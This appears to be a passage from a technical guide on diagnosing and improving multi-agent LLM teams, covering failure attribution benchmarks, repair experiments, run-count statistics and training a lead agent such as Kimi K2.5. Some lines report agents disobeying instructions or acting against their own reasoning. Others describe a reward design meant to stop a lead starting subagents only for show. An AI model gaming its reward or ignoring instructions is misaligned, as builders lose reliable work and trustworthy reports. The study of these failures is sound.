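In the system-design group, when agents disobey instructions, the fix is usually a clearer prompt or a better model, and a missing stopping rule should be added in the software. Changing the topology is more likely to help with repetition and lost history. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), these two failures and conversation resets depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Together, the three account for 20.7% of the failures in the table, which is the most that separate contexts could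 remove. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because separate agents can still repeat each other's work. In the interrupted bug fixes, agents that took over without notes ran the same tests again.

When a misalignment failure comes from withheld information, a new topology can route that information directly to the agent that needs it. Misalignment also includes agents that ignore information they receive or act against their own reasoning, and a new topology won't do much for those.

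Some topologies may also be prone to particular failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasts on prediction markets. In one, a chain of agents committed to a confident probability because later stages didn't check whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another, agents criticising each other suppressed a correct minority view. In the third, agents seeking consensus converged on a midpoint. There is only one case of each, so these are failures to look for in a trace rather than established tendencies.

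It helps to label successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect checks in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, so incorrect checks are a good warning sign for that model. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so a builder who had read only the failed runs would have blamed a fault that also appeared in half the successful ones.

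### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, a team of agents modelled on a software company. Before the repairs, ChatDev solved 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. Better role prompts raised this to 34.4%. A new topology raised it to 40.6% by replacing a one-way process with a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review.

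These percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks. The new topology may have solved the same eight tasks as the original and five more. In that case, even if the new topology made no real difference, all five differences would go the same way one time in 16. The loop also allowed more rounds of work, so extra compute may explain part of the gain.

On mathematics problems with GPT-4, a better prompt raised the AG2 framework's score from about 85% to 90%. A new topology with a separate verifier made no significant difference (p = 0.4). Prompt repairs take less work to try than a new topology and did about as well overall, so they should come first unless the trace shows a structural fault.

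### How well software finds the faulty step

Reading long traces takes hours, and researchers have built methods that identify the agent and the step at fault. The table gives some of the newest results, in percent.

| Failures | Method | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, longer traces | Opus 5, direct prompt | 82 | 36 |
| Who&When, longer traces | Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 79 | 39 |
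| Who&When, longer traces | GPT-5.6 Sol, direct prompt | 57 | 25 |
| LongRCA-Mini | GPT-5.6 Sol with RCTA | 65 | 30 |
| LongRCA-Mini | Kimi K3 with RCTA | 62 | 32 |
| TraceElephant | RecordRoute | – | 27 |
| CatchBench | RecordRoute | – | 37 |
| Who&When Pro, injected errors | RecordRoute | 85 | 89 |

The first three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). All the scores are multiples of 1/28, so they were probably computed from 28 traces. If so, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the exact step is a single trace.

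*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 natural failures averaging 156 steps. Its method, RCTA, picks out suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in the instructions the agent received. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full set, RCTA identified the right role in 51.1% of cases and the exact step in 24.1%. Always choosing the role most often at fault in each source would have scored 40.3% on roles.

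People find the task hard too. When two annotators labelled the same trace, they agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3%. More than a third of the paired step labels were over 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements afterwards, but often several steps can reasonably count as the cause, and an exact-step score counts only one as correct.

The result in the last row looks much better because the failures are artificial. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run up to some point and then injects an error, so the correct label is certain. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds these errors with a simple model that compares words and character strings in different steps. On agent frameworks missing from its training data, the model found 49.0% of the errors, no better than always naming the last step (49.4%). Injected errors may therefore leave a recognizable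 mark that natural errors don't.

Automatic attribution is good enough to suggest where to start reading a trace. On CatchBench, where traces average about nine steps, the three steps RecordRoute ranked as most likely to be at fault included the faulty one 77.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for a random choice. A builder can replay all three, but longer traces will need a longer list.

### How many runs a comparison needs

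Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average difference between two independent runs is 2/√π, or about 1.13, times the standard deviation σ of one run:

σ = 7 / 1.13 ≈ 6.2 points

If the builder runs two setups once each on a task, and both vary by this amount, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 6.2, or about 8.8 points. Over 30 tasks, the ProgramBench standard error is 8.8/√30, or about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval is about 3.1 points either way. Both assumptions can fail. Real scores occasionally collapse, for example when a program doesn't build, and one 75-point collapse shifts a 30-task average by 2.5 points. Runs also aren't independent if a server fault affects many of them at once.

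To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% level, a builder needs about N pairs of runs:

N = (2.8 × 8.8 / d)²

| True difference | Pairs of runs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 24 | 48 |
| 3 points | 67 | 134 |
| 2 points | 150 | 300 |
| 1 point | 600 | 1,200 |

At the average prices Lyu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, 150 paired comparisons of a single-agent run with a team run would cost about $3,600. For small jobs, a 2-point improvement may never earn back the money spent proving it.

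New tasks are usually worth more than reruns of old ones. If the true effect of a topology varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, then for n tasks with r runs per setup the standard error is

SE = √((τ² + 2σ²/r) / n)

When τ is 8 points, running 30 tasks five times each gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while running 150 tasks once each gives 1.0. Repeating the same 30 tasks can precisely measure how the topology performs on them, but the builder wants to know how it will perform on future tasks.

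Comparing two setups on pass-or-fail tasks takes many runs. If success rates are near 50% and results are independent, running 30 tasks per setup leaves a standard error of about 13 percentage points on the difference between their success rates.

Choosing the best of several topologies by score adds another error. If four topologies are equally good, the top scorer over 30 tasks will on average look 1.2 points better than it is, so the builder should test it again on new tasks. The builder should also rerun either every task or none, because repeating only the disappointing runs raises the average even when the topology is no better.

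### Changing the topology during a run

Sometimes the fault appears while the team is still working. One response is to re-route, or choose a topology again. *AdaptOrch* does this when merged outputs disagree. Re-routing can require another full run. Suppose the layered supplier team costs $12 and takes 70 minutes, and one run in five ends in a conflict. If each conflict leads to one re-route with the same price and duration, the average rises to $14.40 and 84 minutes, but a user whose run conflicts pays $24 and waits 140 minutes. If only the price formats conflict, it is much cheaper to keep the reports and have one agent convert the prices.

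The other response is to replan when a hidden dependency appears. Suppose the agent researching supplier C learns at minute 20 that C buys a key part from supplier A, and the report on A will be ready at minute 30. If the lead pauses C's agent until then, the recommendation comes 10 minutes late. If the agent continues, it will have to redo 20 minutes of work with probability p. The expected delay is then 20p minutes, so pausing is faster when p is above one half. Pausing also uses almost no tokens, so it is still preferable when p is slightly below one half. Still better, C's agent could spend the 10 minutes on questions that don't involve A.

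Replanning adds more overhead if it moves unfinished work to another agent, because that requires a handoff. Each run needs a limit on replanning, just as it does on retries.

It is hard to know when to switch topologies. In *LongRCA Bench*, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and it may not have been recognizable at the time. Zhang and colleagues note that their study doesn't test whether early warnings improve results. Definite events, such as a failed input check or two agents writing to the same file, are therefore safer triggers than a model's assessment that the run is going badly.

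Qi and colleagues observe that existing systems mostly lack a way to turn a diagnosis into a new topology or new roles. A builder can do this manually by adding each discovered dependency to the graph, so that the next run starts with it.

### Training a lead to organize its own team

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models trained to coordinate would replace hand-written roles and fixed numbers of subagents. Less than six months later, Moonshot AI published the technical report for Kimi K2.5, the clearest public example of a model trained this way.

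The method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, trains only the lead. It divides a task and starts subagents, whose model stays fixed. If both changed together, it would be hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad division or bad work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* gives the lead's reward as

r = r(perf) + λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish)

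The first term rewards the result of the task, the second rewards running work in parallel, and the third rewards having every subagent finish, which discourages the lead from starting subagents only for show.

The parallel term is meant to keep the lead from doing everything itself when it could start other agents, a failure called serial collapse in Kimi's own account. Feedback from subagents is late and sparse. Early in training, the lead also divides tasks badly, so working alone probably brings more reward, and the lead may never practise delegating enough to improve. The extra rewards make it try delegating. Training then gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that in the end the reward depends only on the task's result and the lead can't gain by starting needless subagents.

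Kimi counts time in critical steps, a measure based on the critical path:

critical steps = Σ over stages of (lead's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Three subagents that run in parallel and take 20, 20 and 40 steps add 40 steps to the count. Splitting off more work lowers the count only if it shortens the slowest part.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the trained team cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online, the team scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. But a single agent that also managed its context scored 74.9%, so better use of one context could account for 14.3 of the 17.8 points. According to the survey, Kimi hasn't published enough about its data, optimizer and ablations (tests with parts removed) for others to reproduce the method. So it is unclear how much the training added beyond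 giving the model subagents.

### A trained lead or a fixed rule

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as leads on 400 tasks of eight kinds, giving each lead the same pool of subagent models. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its average score was 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. On wide web searches, which suit parallel work especially well, Kimi K2.5 scored 12.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time, with only a moderate number of parallel subagents. Merging reports was the weakest skill overall.

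Kimi K2.5 still worked in parallel on new tasks, but this didn't reliably help. The test also differed from its training, because the lead couldn't use tools or see all of the task, and its subagents ran on other models. Fixed rules can transfer poorly too. *AdaptOrch*'s thresholds send a task with four suppliers to the wrong topology, and Kim and colleagues' equation led to poor choices for newer models.

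A fixed rule needs little more than a dependency graph, while training a lead takes specialized hardware and many examples. *ParaAgent* (2026) used 16 H200 processors and 10,906 example runs to teach a small model to make up to three tool calls at once, a much simpler task than leading a team. Most builders would use a lead that someone else has trained, such as Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. They would still pay to run its subagents, and the published reward used to train it has no term for token use. In *SwarmBench*, higher spending generally went with better scores on mathematics and file downloads, but not on most of the other tasks.

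A fixed rule is also easier to correct than a trained lead. A builder can work out by hand which threshold sent a task to the wrong topology and change it. A trained lead's trace shows which subagents it started, but it is hard to tell why, and changing that behavior may take more training. SwarmExp, by Gao and colleagues, falls between the two. It extracts written lessons from earlier runs and adds them to the lead's context, which improved results on several kinds of task. A builder can read those lessons and delete a bad one.

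Neither Kimi nor Gao and colleagues compare a trained lead with a fixed rule on the same tasks at the same cost. A builder can make that comparison with the run counts above, after capping the number of subagents and logging every plan. If the trained lead often departs from the dependency graph and still scores higher, the graph may contain arrows the task doesn't need.
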